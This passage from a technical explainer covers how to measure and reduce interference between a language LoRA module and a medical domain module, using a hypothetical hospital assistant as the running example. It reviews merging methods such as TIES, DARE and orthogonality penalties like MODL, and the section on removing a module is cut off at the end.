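Results on individual questions can obscure each module's contribution even more. Suppose a patient asks in Swahili how many tablets to take, and the base model neither understands the question nor knows the dose. The Swahili module lets the model understand the question and the medical module supplies the dose, so the model needs both to answer correctly. For another question, either module alone might be enough. In the table, a correct answer is scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

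| Question | Base | Swahili only | Medical only | Both | Interaction | Shapley value of each module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both modules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Needs either module | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley values are the same for both questions, but deleting one module would lose the answer to the tablet question and keep the other answer. If a test contained equal numbers of the two kinds of question, the interactions would cancel and the modules would appear independent. The engineers should therefore also count how many answers follow each pattern.

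### Choosing the comparison without a module

A module's measured effect also depends on what the engineers compare it with. *An Efficient Approach for Studying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) measures a language's contribution by subtracting the score without that language from the score with it, keeping the task adapter the same. This is simple unless another part of the system has adjusted to the language module, in which case "without the module" can mean either that it was removed after training or that it was never used.

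In *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, Kunz and Holmström (2024) tested both, using ready-made language adapters for two multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT. They trained a task adapter on top of an English language adapter, as in MAD-X. To test in another language, they kept the English adapter, removed it, or replaced it with the adapter for that language. They also trained and tested a separate task adapter with no language adapter. The table gives accuracy on the Swahili part of XNLI, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds.

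| Base model | Swahili adapter | English adapter kept | Language adapter removed | Language adapter never used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 65.2 | 59.0 | 62.4 | 62.7 |
| mBERT | 37.4 | 47.7 | 40.8 | 48.2 |

The Swahili adapter's effect depends on the base model. On XLM-R, it raises accuracy by 2.8 points compared with removing it and by 6.2 points compared with keeping the English adapter. On mBERT, it lowers accuracy by 3.4 and 10.3 points on the same comparisons, to close to the 33% expected from guessing.

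The last two columns show that switching a module off can overstate its contribution. On mBERT, removing the language adapter after training left an accuracy of 40.8%, but the system that never had one reached 48.2%. The 7.4-point gap probably arose because the task adapter had adjusted to the English adapter and worked badly without it. A plain on–off test would count those points as part of the language adapter's contribution. The hospital can avoid this problem by training its two modules independently. If it trains the medical module on top of a language module instead, it would also need to test a medical module trained directly on the base model.

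Across three sets of tests and many languages, Kunz and Holmström found no consistent benefit from language adapters. On XLM-R, systems averaged 72.6% whether they switched to the right language adapter or never used one.

### Why the effects do not add

Non-linear functions are one reason that two modules' effects don't add up, but the effects would fail to add even in a network without any. Take two layers with base weights W₁ and W₂. The language module adds L₁ and L₂ to them, and the domain module adds D₁ and D₂. An input passes through the first layer and then the second, so the network multiplies it by

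(W₂ + L₂ + D₂)(W₁ + L₁ + D₁)

Multiplying out gives nine terms:

| Terms | Modules that must be on |
|---|---|
| W₂W₁ | None |
| W₂L₁ + L₂W₁ + L₂L₁ | Language |
| W₂D₁ + D₂W₁ + D₂D₁ | Domain |
| L₂D₁ + D₂L₁ | Both |

The last two terms belong to neither module alone, like the cross terms from adding thin LoRA matrices. Unlike those cross terms, they appear even when the engineers add the full updates correctly. In L₂D₁, the language module's second-layer update acts on a change the domain module made in the first layer.

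For example, let W, L and D be single numbers, with W = 1, L = 0.1 and D = 0.2 in both layers. The base gives 1, the language module alone gives 1.1² = 1.21, and the domain module alone gives 1.2² = 1.44. Adding the separate effects predicts 1 + 0.21 + 0.44 = 1.65, but both modules together give 1.3² = 1.69. The extra 0.04 comes from 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1.

Even a small interaction can become large in a deep model, because the number of cross terms grows with depth. Suppose the updates are ten times smaller, 0.01 and 0.02. With two layers, the interaction accounts for 0.7% of the total change. With 32 layers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the additive prediction is 2.26 and the actual result is 2.58, so the interaction accounts for 20% of the change. Real layers multiply matrices, so cross terms can also cancel or vanish. L₂D₁ is zero if the domain module's first-layer update writes only in directions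 that the language module's second-layer update maps to zero. An engineer can't check this by comparing L₁ with D₁, because the interacting updates are in different layers.

The layers of a single language adapter also interact, as Houlsby and colleagues found with task adapters. *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters* (2024) reports that switching off one layer usually changed perplexity little, but switching off either of the last two raised it above 100 in every language. Switching off several layers in a row did more damage, especially in Hebrew and Arabic, which differ more from English, the base model's language, than German and French do.

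### When separate effects would stay separate

Researchers have a name for the condition under which adding one update would leave another's effect alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call it *weight disentanglement*. Write f(x; W) for the model's output on input x with weights W. For the hospital's two modules at full strength, disentanglement requires that

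- f(x; W₀ + ΔW_Swahili + ΔW_medical) = f(x; W₀ + ΔW_Swahili) if x is of the kind the Swahili module trained on;
- f(x; W₀ + ΔW_Swahili + ΔW_medical) = f(x; W₀ + ΔW_medical) if x is of the kind the medical module trained on;
- f(x; W₀ + ΔW_Swahili + ΔW_medical) = f(x; W₀) for any other input.

The full definition requires the same when the updates are applied at other strengths. If the modules met this definition, the medical module would have no effect on Swahili news, so an audit of the Swahili module alone would still be valid for news after the hospital switched on the medical one.

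The hospital can measure how much its modules interfere with each other. For each kind of input, the engineers compare the model's predictions with only the relevant module on and with both on, and count how often they differ. If 4% of predictions change on Swahili news and 7% on English medical text, the *disentanglement error* is 0.04 + 0.07 = 0.11. The measure doesn't require correct answers, so the engineers could use thousands of ungraded texts. But a low error doesn't mean the model is good, since a useless module can also leave the other module's predictions unchanged.

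Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured the error on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, for tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. The error was low near the pretrained weights and grew when they scaled the updates above full strength. Adding the updates for eight tasks to the smallest of three CLIP models raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, only about three-quarters of what the separately trained models achieved on their own tasks. Randomly initialised models did not show disentanglement, so it seems to develop during pretraining.

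Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove that disentanglement follows if two tasks rely on entirely different internal features of the model. The proof treats the network as approximately linear for small changes in its weights. They acknowledge that the condition rarely holds in practice, and that the guarantee fails if the tasks share even one feature. A Swahili module and a medical module almost certainly share some features, because both have to deal with sentences, questions and numbers.

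A more basic difficulty for the hospital is that the definition assumes the two kinds of input do not overlap, but a medical question in Swahili belongs to both. For such a question, the first condition would require the assistant to answer exactly as it would with the Swahili module alone, and the second would require it to answer exactly as it would with the medical module alone. Both can hold only if those answers are the same, and then there would be no point in using the modules together. Disentanglement is therefore a useful standard for ordinary Swahili conversation and English discharge summaries, where one module should have no effect. For medical questions in Swahili, the engineers still need the four configurations.

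### Gains that do not depend on a module's content

Even a clear gain after adding a module doesn't show that the module's content caused it. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, compared real modules with modules that had learned nothing. They collected 958 public LoRA modules for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and chose 62 tasks, including science questions, mathematics and the classification of tweets. For each task they had 100 labelled examples, and they proceeded as follows:

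1. Train a new LoRA module for the task on the 100 examples.
2. Pick 30 of the public modules and merge them with the new one. Use the same 100 examples to tune how strongly each module acts in each weight matrix, which takes up to 6,720 settings for the public modules.
3. Repeat the merge, but first replace the numbers in the public modules with random ones of the same typical size. Leave the new module as it is.

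| Configuration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 46.7% |
| New module alone | 65.7% |
| 30 public modules, without the new one | 65.2% |
| New module and 30 public modules | 67.5% |
| New module and 30 random modules | 67.2% |

Adding public modules to the new one raised accuracy by 1.8 points, compared with 1.5 for random modules, so at most 0.3 points of the gain can have come from what the public modules had learned. Liu, Je and colleagues suspect that tuning a merged model limits overfitting to the 100 examples. They tried several standard ways of limiting overfitting during training, but none did as well, so the cause of the gain is still uncertain.

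The modules' content did matter in some conditions. Real public modules did better than random ones when the researchers had only ten examples per task. The researchers also tried merging each new module with the modules they had trained for the other 61 tasks. The most relevant of these gave larger gains than the public modules had, but the gain shrank to about the level of random modules as more of the top-ranked modules were excluded. A medical module is closely related to medical questions, so the hospital has reason to expect a real benefit, but it needs a control to demonstrate one.

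A module of random numbers would be a weak control for the hospital. Liu, Je and colleagues tuned the strength of every module, so their procedure could turn down a harmful one. The hospital adds its modules at a fixed strength, so a random module might damage the model, and outperforming it would then prove little. A fairer control is a module of the same size, trained in the same way on questions and answers about another subject, such as tax. If the medical module adds 12 points and the tax module adds 9, most of the medical module's gain probably comes from practice in answering questions rather than from medical content.

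### Facts held in two modules

Some answers need a fact from each module. Suppose the Swahili module learned from news reports that a local brand name refers to a certain drug, and the medical module learned the dose of that drug. To answer a patient who asks for the dose by brand name, the model must link the two facts. Chen, Hoang and colleagues argue in *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (2025) that adding LoRA modules together is unlikely to produce this link.

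They prove a theorem for a much simplified transformer. It has one layer and one attention head, which gives equal weight to all earlier tokens. Its embeddings are random and stay fixed, and training changes only the output matrix of a very wide feed-forward network. Each module has rank 1 and changes a single fact. Let v be the network's internal activation for the prompt in question. The smallest update that changes the answer is

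ΔW = (new − old) vᵀ / ‖v‖²

where "new" and "old" are vectors that represent the two answers. The update acts on any prompt in proportion to its overlap with v.

Suppose one module has learned that Ana's spouse is Ben, and another that Ben was born in Mombasa. The prompt "birthplace of Ana's spouse" partly overlaps with the prompts both modules were trained on. Adding the modules together therefore pushes the output towards both Ben and Mombasa, when only Mombasa is right. Giving the second module more weight might produce the right answer here, but the model would still not be using the first fact to find the second, and the same weights would fail on other questions.

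The theorem applies to models with a single layer, as its authors acknowledge. Such a model has no later step in which to look up Ben's birthplace after identifying Ben. Large models have dozens of layers and therefore do have later steps, so the theorem doesn't show whether they fail in the same way.

Chen and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They made up 100 chains linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city, and phrased each question in 50 ways. They trained one LoRA module on the spouses and another on the cities. Models with both modules correctly named the city of a person's spouse less than 10% of the time, even when the prompt told them to reason step by step. Models with a module trained directly on the two-step answers scored 100%.

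A single module trained on both the spouses and the cities scored between 0% and 10.9%, hardly better than two separate modules. The experiment therefore does not show that separating the facts caused the failure to combine them. The models may have had trouble linking any newly learned facts.

Accuracy improved when the researchers added worked two-step examples about other, invented people to the training data of both modules. On test questions with real names, the models then scored between 73.5% and 95.1% when the Arrow router chose between modules, but no more than 14.7% when the modules were averaged. Adding the examples to only one module's training data gave scores between 8.8% and 35.3% with Arrow. The hospital could try adding similar worked examples about brand names and doses. Both modules would then be trained on some of the same material, which the engineers would have to list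 in both data records.

### What to score

One accuracy figure per configuration is not enough because it can combine medical and language errors. In the illustrative example, if the graders accepted only answers that were medically correct and in Swahili, the pair could have scored 61% even though 70% of its answers were medically correct, because 9% of all answers were medically correct but in English. The interaction of −9 would then come entirely from language errors, which more medical training would not fix. The engineers should record medical accuracy in any language, output-language fidelity, and the share of answers that pass on both.

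*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) provides an automatic score for fidelity. The language-identification program fastText checks each line of an answer, and the answer passes only if every line is in the right language. The *line-level pass rate* is the share of answers that pass. For a second score, the passing answers are checked for stray words in another language.

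Pass rates can differ widely between base models. When users wrote in one of 15 languages and expected a reply in the same language, Llama 3 70B passed 46.0% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B passed 99.0%. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between the 8B versions. If the hospital builds on Llama 3.1 and its answers begin to slip into English, comparing the four configurations should show which module is responsible. With Llama 3, much of the problem could be present before anyone adds a module.

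Swahili was not among the 15 languages, so the hospital would first have to test the method on its own text. Marchisio and colleagues apply the program only to lines of more than four words, which would exclude many answers about doses. A bigger gap is that, for languages in the Latin alphabet, their check for stray words looks only for characters from other scripts. Swahili and English both use the Latin alphabet, so an English phrase in the middle of a Swahili sentence would pass. The hospital would need a Swahili speaker to check a sample, or a list of common English words that leaves out drug names.

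The engineers should also test all four configurations on abilities that neither module is supposed to change. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained two LoRA modules on easier school mathematics problems and tested them together on harder ones. A seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics solved 68% of the hard problems without the modules, 34% with the two averaged, and 27% with Arrow. On a smaller mathematics model, the share of solutions written as computer code fell from 12% to zero, and calculation errors rose from 29% to 56% of answers. The modules had trained only on solutions in ordinary language, which probably suppressed the model's use of code for calculation. The results cover only the base model and the combinations, so they don't show whether the modules interfered with each other or whether either one would have done the damage alone.

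Finally, the engineers need to know how much the scores vary by chance. With three versions of each module, trained with different random seeds, they can calculate the interaction for nine pairs and see whether it keeps the same sign. The choice of questions adds uncertainty. With 250 questions and scores near 60%, each score has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The interaction combines four scores, so if their errors were independent, its standard error would be 6.2 points, and a result of −9 points could easily be chance. Reducing that standard error to 3 points would take about 1,070 questions. Using the same questions in every configuration usually reduces the number needed, because questions that are hard for the base model tend to be hard for the other configurations.

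## Reducing interference between modules

Suppose the hospital repeats the four-configuration test with enough questions, and its two modules together still score about nine points less than their separate gains predict. The engineers can alter the finished updates before adding them, or retrain the modules to interfere less. Altering the updates is quick and requires no patient records. Retraining has produced the best result so far for a language module paired with a domain module, but the method used lets each module's data affect the other's weights.

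### Altering the updates after training

The simplest remedy is to weaken both updates by the same factor, λ:

W = W₀ + λ(ΔW_Swahili + ΔW_medical)

Engineers normally choose λ by trying several values on test questions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (*TIES-Merging*, 2023) use a recommended value of 0.4 when they have no such questions.

Weakening both updates shrinks the interaction faster than it shrinks each module's own effect, because the interaction comes from multiplying one update by the other. In the earlier two-layer example, with updates of 0.1 and 0.2, halving both cuts the interaction from 0.04 to 0.01 but only roughly halves each module's own effect. That lost benefit can still matter. In *Audit Before You Merge*, halving the updates restored the merged model's performance in school mathematics but not in programming.

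Scaling multiplies every number in an update by the same factor. Two widely used methods, TIES and DARE, discard some of the numbers. The table uses invented updates to show what each method does to three weights.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili update | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| Medical update | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Plain sum | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Sum scaled by 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
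| TIES | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| DARE, one random draw | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

In the plain sum, the two modules push the first weight in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. They push the third weight in the same direction, further than either module did in training. Halving the sum corrects the third weight but leaves the first even closer to zero.

TIES, the method that Yadav and colleagues introduced, works in three steps:

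1. Trim each update by keeping its largest numbers, whatever their sign, and setting the rest to zero. The standard recipe keeps the top 20%, but this example keeps two numbers out of three. The Swahili update becomes (0.6, 0, 0.5) and the medical update becomes (−0.4, 0, 0.7).
2. Elect a sign for each weight by comparing the total of the positive numbers with the total of the negative ones. For the first weight, 0.6 beats 0.4, so the sign is positive.
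3. Average the numbers that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros. The first weight gets 0.6, from the Swahili module alone. The third gets the average of 0.5 and 0.7.

With only two modules, the larger number is kept in every conflict. If the medical update were 15 times as large as the Swahili one, as can happen with public modules, its numbers would be kept in nearly all conflicts.

TIES also makes a merged module harder to remove. Subtracting the medical update after plain addition leaves exactly the Swahili update, but after TIES it leaves (1.0, −0.2, −0.1), which isn't close to either module. The operator would have to go back to the original base weights and the separate Swahili file.

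DARE (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023, *Language Models are Super Mario*) drops numbers from an update at random instead of by size. It drops each number with probability p and divides the remaining numbers by 1 − p, so with p = 0.5 they double. In the draw shown in the table, the Swahili update lost its first number and became (0, −0.2, 1.0), while the medical update lost its third and became (−0.8, 0.4, 0). The average over many draws approaches the original update. For example, the first Swahili number is 0 in about half the draws and 1.2 in the rest, which averages to about 0.6, its original value.

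Three weights are too few for these errors to cancel out. A real layer adds up thousands of numbers, so its output can stay close to the original even when most of the update is gone. At p = 0.9, two modules both keep their change to the same weight only 1% of the time, so their changes rarely collide directly. Yu and colleagues were able to drop 90%, and sometimes 99%, of the changes from instruction training in language models without much loss.

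DARE may suit the medical module better than the Swahili one. Instruction training usually produced changes to the weights smaller than 0.002. When models continued pretraining on large amounts of text, the changes reached about 0.03 and DARE no longer worked. A Swahili module that learns by predicting plain text is trained in much the same way. Yu and colleagues studied full retraining, so LoRA modules may behave differently, but the engineers should test the thinned Swahili module alone before merging it. An auditor would also have to retest the thinned medical module, because it is a random sample of the one that passed the first audit.

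In the early experiments, TIES did better than scaling when the researchers tuned the settings. Yadav and colleagues merged versions of the text model T5-Large that they had retrained for different tasks. The merged model averaged 73.3 with scaling and 76.9 with TIES, while the separate versions averaged 88.8. On the smaller T5-Base, TIES had a smaller advantage, and it fell 3.5 points behind scaling when the settings were fixed.

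Later results are less favourable. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, merged eight LoRA modules on RoBERTa-large, a text-classification model. Scaled addition averaged 70.0 and TIES 61.3, compared with about 88 for the modules used separately. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged between two and 12 public versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Only plain addition reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model's score, partly because they kept only the top 10% of each update and then multiplied the result by 0.1. They were looking for a better general model, so their averages don't show whether two particular abilities survived a merge.

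### Keeping modules apart during training

The alternative is to prevent interference during training. In a LoRA update BA, the rows of A are the input directions the module responds to, and the columns of B are the directions in which it changes the output. An *orthogonality penalty* is a term in the training loss that grows when two modules use similar directions, so training pushes those directions towards right angles.

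*Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023) describes an early version, O-LoRA, for models that learn one task after another. It freezes each finished module and trains the next one in directions the earlier modules don't use. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the penalty for a new module t and an earlier module i as

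‖BᵢᵀBₜ‖²

This adds up the squared overlaps between every output direction of one module and every output direction of the other. Two directions at right angles contribute nothing, and two directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.6 contribute 0.36. The constraint is one-sided because only the new module changes.

*A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* (2026) applies a similar penalty, ‖W₁W₂ᵀ‖², to modules that control the appearance of artificial lung nodules in chest X-rays. W₁ and W₂ are the two modules' updates, and the penalty reduces overlap between their input directions. In the examples shown, images made with two modules trained this way matched the requested features better than images made with separately trained modules. The overlap between the updates also fell sharply, but this is weak evidence of success because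 the penalty is designed to reduce it.

Updates at right angles can still interfere. Suppose the Swahili module responds to the direction (1, 0) and the medical module to (0, 1). These directions don't overlap at all, yet a hidden state of (1, 1) triggers both modules. Zhang and Zhou point out that when a merged layer receives a hidden state h₁ from the first task, the second module disturbs the result by adding B₂A₂h₁. The size of this disturbance depends on how A₂ responds to the first task's text, which nobody can learn by comparing the two modules' weights. Their method, OSRM, therefore sets the second module's input directions before training begins:

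1. Run samples from the first task through the base model and collect the hidden states at each layer.
2. Find the r directions in which those hidden states are weakest.
3. Use these directions as the starting value of A₂, start B₂ at zero, and train the second module as usual.

On RoBERTa-large, this raised the average for eight merged modules from 70.0 to 76.6 and lowered their average when used alone by only 0.2 points. On T5-large, the merged average rose from 53.0 to 55.8, more than 30 points below the average for the separate modules. No direction was completely unused, so some disturbance always remained. Freezing A₂ at its starting value would have kept the disturbance lower, but doing so made the second module noticeably worse at its own task.

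To apply a *consistency loss*, the engineers would run English clinical text through the model twice during training, once with only the medical module on and once with both modules on, and penalise any difference between the two sets of predictions. A matching loss on Swahili text would protect the Swahili module. This in effect trains the modules to meet the definition of weight disentanglement. It seems more sensible than constraining the angles between the modules' matrices, because the hospital cares about the model's answers.

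### Three tests of overlap and geometry

If overlapping directions cause interference, modules that overlap less should combine better. Cao, Truong and Lizarraga (2025), in *Efficient Modular Learning through Naive LoRA Summation*, tested this in GPT-2 Small, an old 117-million-parameter model. They trained rank-4 modules on questions and answers about mathematics, medicine and finance, added the modules in pairs, and compared each pair with one module trained on both datasets. They measured overlap as the root mean square, across 36 weight matrices, of the cosine similarity between the two modules' updates.

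| Pair | Overlap | Perplexity, one module trained on both | Perplexity, two modules added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and medicine | 0.051 | 482.9 | 438.9 | −9.1% |
| Mathematics and finance | 0.058 | 93.8 | 98.1 | +4.5% |
| Finance and medicine | 0.071 | 205.6 | 262.3 | +27.6% |

The pairs of modules with more overlap did worse. The three points lie almost on a straight line, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this could be chance. Adding all three modules raised perplexity by 50% compared with joint training. The link between overlap and performance disappeared when they added a module trained on two domains to a module for the third.

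The overlaps are also all tiny. A value of 0.071 corresponds to nearly a right angle, and is far below the 0.6 that Lasbordes and colleagues found between languages in the middle layers of Qwen3. A difference of 0.02 seems unlikely to cause a 37-point swing in perplexity. More likely, the overlap and the extra perplexity share a cause, such as similar wording in the finance and medical questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate interference as the hospital would measure it, because the baseline was a jointly trained module rather than each module alone.

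A more direct test forces the modules' outputs to be exactly orthogonal. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, did this for SDXL, an image generator, with a method called *Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout*. With two modules at equal strength, it works as follows at each adapted layer:

1. Compute both modules' outputs for the same input.
2. Randomly assign each position in the output to one of the modules, and set the other module's number there to zero.
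3. Double the remaining numbers to make up for those removed, then add the two outputs.

The two outputs are always at exactly right angles because no position contains a number from both modules. Zhang and colleagues trained one module for each of 30 concepts, then used each merging method to generate four images for every pair, or 1,740 images per method. They compared plain addition, the orthogonal method, and ordinary random dropping, in which both modules may keep a number at the same position.

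Five people judged which images better showed both concepts. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal method in 81.3% of cases, mainly because dropping numbers from the outputs made the images worse. Ordinary dropping is a fairer comparison, since it also discards half of each output. The judges preferred the orthogonal method to it in 52.7% of cases, close to a tie. Strict orthogonality had not separated the concepts' meanings any better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some interaction between modules may even help, because plain addition, which allows it without restriction, gave the best images.

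The third test concerns access control, where a company might give each employee only the domain modules they are allowed to use. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) trained modules for different subjects on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using a variant of LoRA that treats an update's direction and size separately. They then merged two or three modules, either by averaging the updates directly or by *geometry-aware merging*, which scales each update to length 1, averages the directions, and restores the size.

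On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, merged Llama models scored about 0.5% with either method. The model scored about 0.7% before it had any domain module, and single modules averaged 12.4% on three selected subjects, so merging had removed practically everything the modules added. (In another of the paper's tables, the average gain from a single module on SimpleQA is only 1.1 points, which is difficult to reconcile with 12.4%.) Scores this close to zero don't test much, because a method that reduced interference slightly could easily have left the score at 0.5%. Mistral's scores, about 1.2% with both methods, aren't much more informative.

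The two methods could also differ only slightly. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues describe the updates as nearly parallel, and averaging two nearly parallel directions gives almost the same result with or without scaling them first. The modules may have been so similar because they all built on one shared module. Averaging similar updates more carefully didn't help, but the experiment didn't test orthogonal updates.

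*PermDoRA* is more informative about privacy. The researchers used the model's predicted probabilities to score how familiar each question was, then checked whether the scores distinguished questions on a module's own subject from other questions. They report the AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random question on the subject above a random one outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Single Llama modules averaged 0.65 and merged ones about 0.61.

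Someone who can see the hospital's predicted probabilities might therefore get a weak indication of what its medical module trained on, even after a merge. The result varied a lot between runs for one of the three subjects, and it concerns whole subjects, not individual patients. But it shows that storing a domain in its own module doesn't keep that domain private while the module is in use.

### MODL: orthogonality across a language and a domain

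None of these tests combined a language with a domain. *One Domain, Many Tongues* does, in the satellite-image experiment mentioned earlier. The base was LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that learned to describe images mostly in English. The domain module trained on English questions about satellite images, and the language module trained on text-only instructions in the target languages. The method, called MODL, trains both modules in the same run, alternating between the two kinds of data, and adds this penalty at every adapted layer the modules share:

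‖Â_D Â_Lᵀ‖² + ‖B̂_Dᵀ B̂_L‖²

D is the domain module and L is the language module. The hats mean that each direction has length 1, so shrinking the modules doesn't reduce the penalty. The first term penalizes overlap between the modules' input directions, and the second penalizes overlap between their output directions. Unlike O-LoRA's penalty, this one changes both modules, and it applies throughout training.

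Each training run lasted 1,000 steps, and the main systems had three runs with different random seeds. In the test, the model had to classify 2,195 images per language, for example as a tennis court. The scores below are percentages.

| System | Spanish: correct in any language | Spanish: correct and in Spanish | Vietnamese: correct in any language | Vietnamese: correct and in Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
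| Base model, no modules | 49 | 32 | 39 | 36 |
| Separate modules, merged with TIES | 52 | 5 | 60 | 3 |
| Separate modules, merged by layer swapping | 46 | 14 | 42 | 27 |
| Joint training, no constraint | 48 | 14 | 33 | 8 |
| Joint training with a consistency loss | 43 | 5 | 49 | 4 |
| Joint training with the orthogonality penalty (MODL) | 79 | 58 | 63 | 59 |

Only MODL beat the base model at answering correctly in the right language. Layer swapping was the best of the mergers but still did worse than the base model. TIES preserved the domain module's knowledge fairly well but not the language module's abilities. It answered 68% of the English questions correctly in English, but almost none of the Spanish questions correctly in Spanish.

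The penalty also protected abilities that neither module was meant to change. On a reading test without images, the base model scored 70% in Spanish and 58% in Vietnamese. Plain joint training reduced these scores to 29% and 27%, while MODL kept them at 68% and 56%. The consistency loss reversed part of the drop from joint training but didn't stop the model from answering in English.

The comparison between joint training with and without the penalty is the most convincing part of the experiment, because the two systems had the same data, budget and seeds. The result was similar across all three MODL seeds, with 58% to 59% in Spanish and 56% to 63% in Vietnamese. It also changed little when the penalty was ten times weaker or stronger. The plain version's averages are, if anything, too high. One of its three runs collapsed and scored zero, so the averages use an earlier checkpoint from that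 run, and that checkpoint did far better than the two runs that finished. The prediction in the research plan, fixed in advance, was that orthogonality would not help and that the consistency loss would work best, so a biased choice of results is less likely.

The comparison with the mergers is weaker. Their modules came from earlier runs whose training data lacked the marker that ends an answer. The models often wrote until they reached the length limit, and the scoring program had to cut off repeated text. O-LoRA and OSRM, which scored almost zero in both languages, also used a domain module with this fault. Correctly trained modules might have merged better, so the gap between 58% and 14% in Spanish can't be attributed to orthogonality alone.

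The experiment was narrow, with one base model and one kind of image question, and its 1,000 training steps covered only 6.8% of the available data. Longer plain joint training probably wouldn't have caught up, though, because doubling its steps brought the share of correct answers in the right language to 4% in Spanish and zero in Vietnamese. The experiment also has no runs with only one module on, because its author cut them when computing time ran short. Without those runs, we can't calculate the interaction between the two modules or tell how much of the failure was present in the language module from the start.

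MODL did poorly with Arabic and Hindi, which don't use the Latin alphabet. Even with a separate training run for each language, only 16% of answers for Arabic and 24% for Hindi were correct and in the right language. The answers were in Arabic or Hindi but usually named the wrong kind of place. Results for Swahili were worse, at 3% with its own run and zero when five languages shared one module. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, so the script can't be the whole explanation. The base model's Swahili was probably too weak for a short training run to build on. The poor Swahili result is the most important limit for the hospital, because the best available method failed in the language its patients use.

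### How the findings may fit together

*One Domain, Many Tongues* suggests that the results disagree because earlier evidence against orthogonality came from text-only models. That can't explain the evidence from Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout, which Zhang and colleagues tested only on images. Another explanation seems more plausible, but it is an inference that no experiment has tested directly.

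Orthogonality within each layer doesn't change the cross-layer terms, so two modules can be orthogonal in every layer and still affect each other's results. This would explain why strict orthogonality did so little for the image modules. It also means MODL's penalty, which compares the modules one layer at a time, can't guarantee that they work independently.

The timing of the constraint may explain much of the rest. Orthogonal Monte Carlo Dropout discards half of each module's output after training, when the modules can no longer adjust to what was removed. MODL trains each module in the directions that the other leaves free, so neither comes to depend on directions it will later lose. OSRM falls in between because it separates the modules at the start of training but doesn't keep them separate afterward.

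The penalty may work mainly by stopping training from damaging the base model, rather than by keeping the modules apart. That would explain why it preserved the base model's reading ability and why none of the runs with it collapsed, while three of the seven unconstrained runs did. The engineers could test this by penalising each module for overlapping with a fixed set of random directions instead of with the other module. If that worked equally well, they would not need to train the modules together.

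### The cost of joint training

The hospital would value that outcome because MODL gives up some of the separation that made modules attractive. Leaving out the scaling to length 1, the first part of the penalty changes the domain module's input directions in proportion to

2A_D A_Lᵀ A_L

The language module's weights, A_L, appear in this expression, so they help determine how the domain module changes throughout training. The same expression with D and L exchanged applies to the language module. In the hospital's case, the clinical records would shape the medical module, and the medical module would in turn shape the Swahili one.

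An auditor could no longer assume that the Swahili file depended only on Swahili text. Deleting the medical file would leave some of the records' influence behind, because the Swahili module would still use directions chosen to avoid the medical module. These directions probably reveal very little about any one patient, but nobody has measured how much. To remove the influence completely, the engineers would have to retrain the Swahili module without the records.

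A one-sided constraint would avoid most of this. The engineers could finish and freeze the Swahili module first, then train the medical module with O-LoRA's penalty, so the records would affect only the medical module. OSRM allows the same order, since the engineers need only hidden states from Swahili text to find the medical module's starting directions. Using OSRM in the opposite direction would be a mistake, because the engineers would have to run clinical records through the base model to set up the Swahili module. *One Domain, Many Tongues* reports discouraging near-zero scores for O-LoRA, but its experiment froze a faulty domain module and then trained the language module. The reverse order, which suits the hospital, is still untested.

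The engineers could also assign each module its own input directions before training. They might draw 96 random directions at right angles to one another, give 32 to the Swahili module and 64 to the medical one, and train only the B matrices. The modules' input directions would then stay orthogonal without either module's data affecting the other. *One Domain, Many Tongues* mentions such methods but does not test them. Fixed directions may leave each module less able to learn its task, as Zhang and Zhou found when they froze A₂, so the engineers would have to check each module alone before checking the pair.

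## Removing a module and testing what remains

Suppose the hospital loses the right to use the clinical records used to train its medical module. Its engineers first trace everywhere the module or its training data went, then delete each affected part or retrain it without the records, and finally test what remains. Tracing is the hardest step. Deleting a known file takes seconds, but a forgotten copy stays in place, and a test can easily miss its effects.

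### When deleting the file is enough

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls a removal procedure exact only if its result matches retraining for every dataset and every deleted item. One successful deletion therefore cannot show that a procedure is exact.

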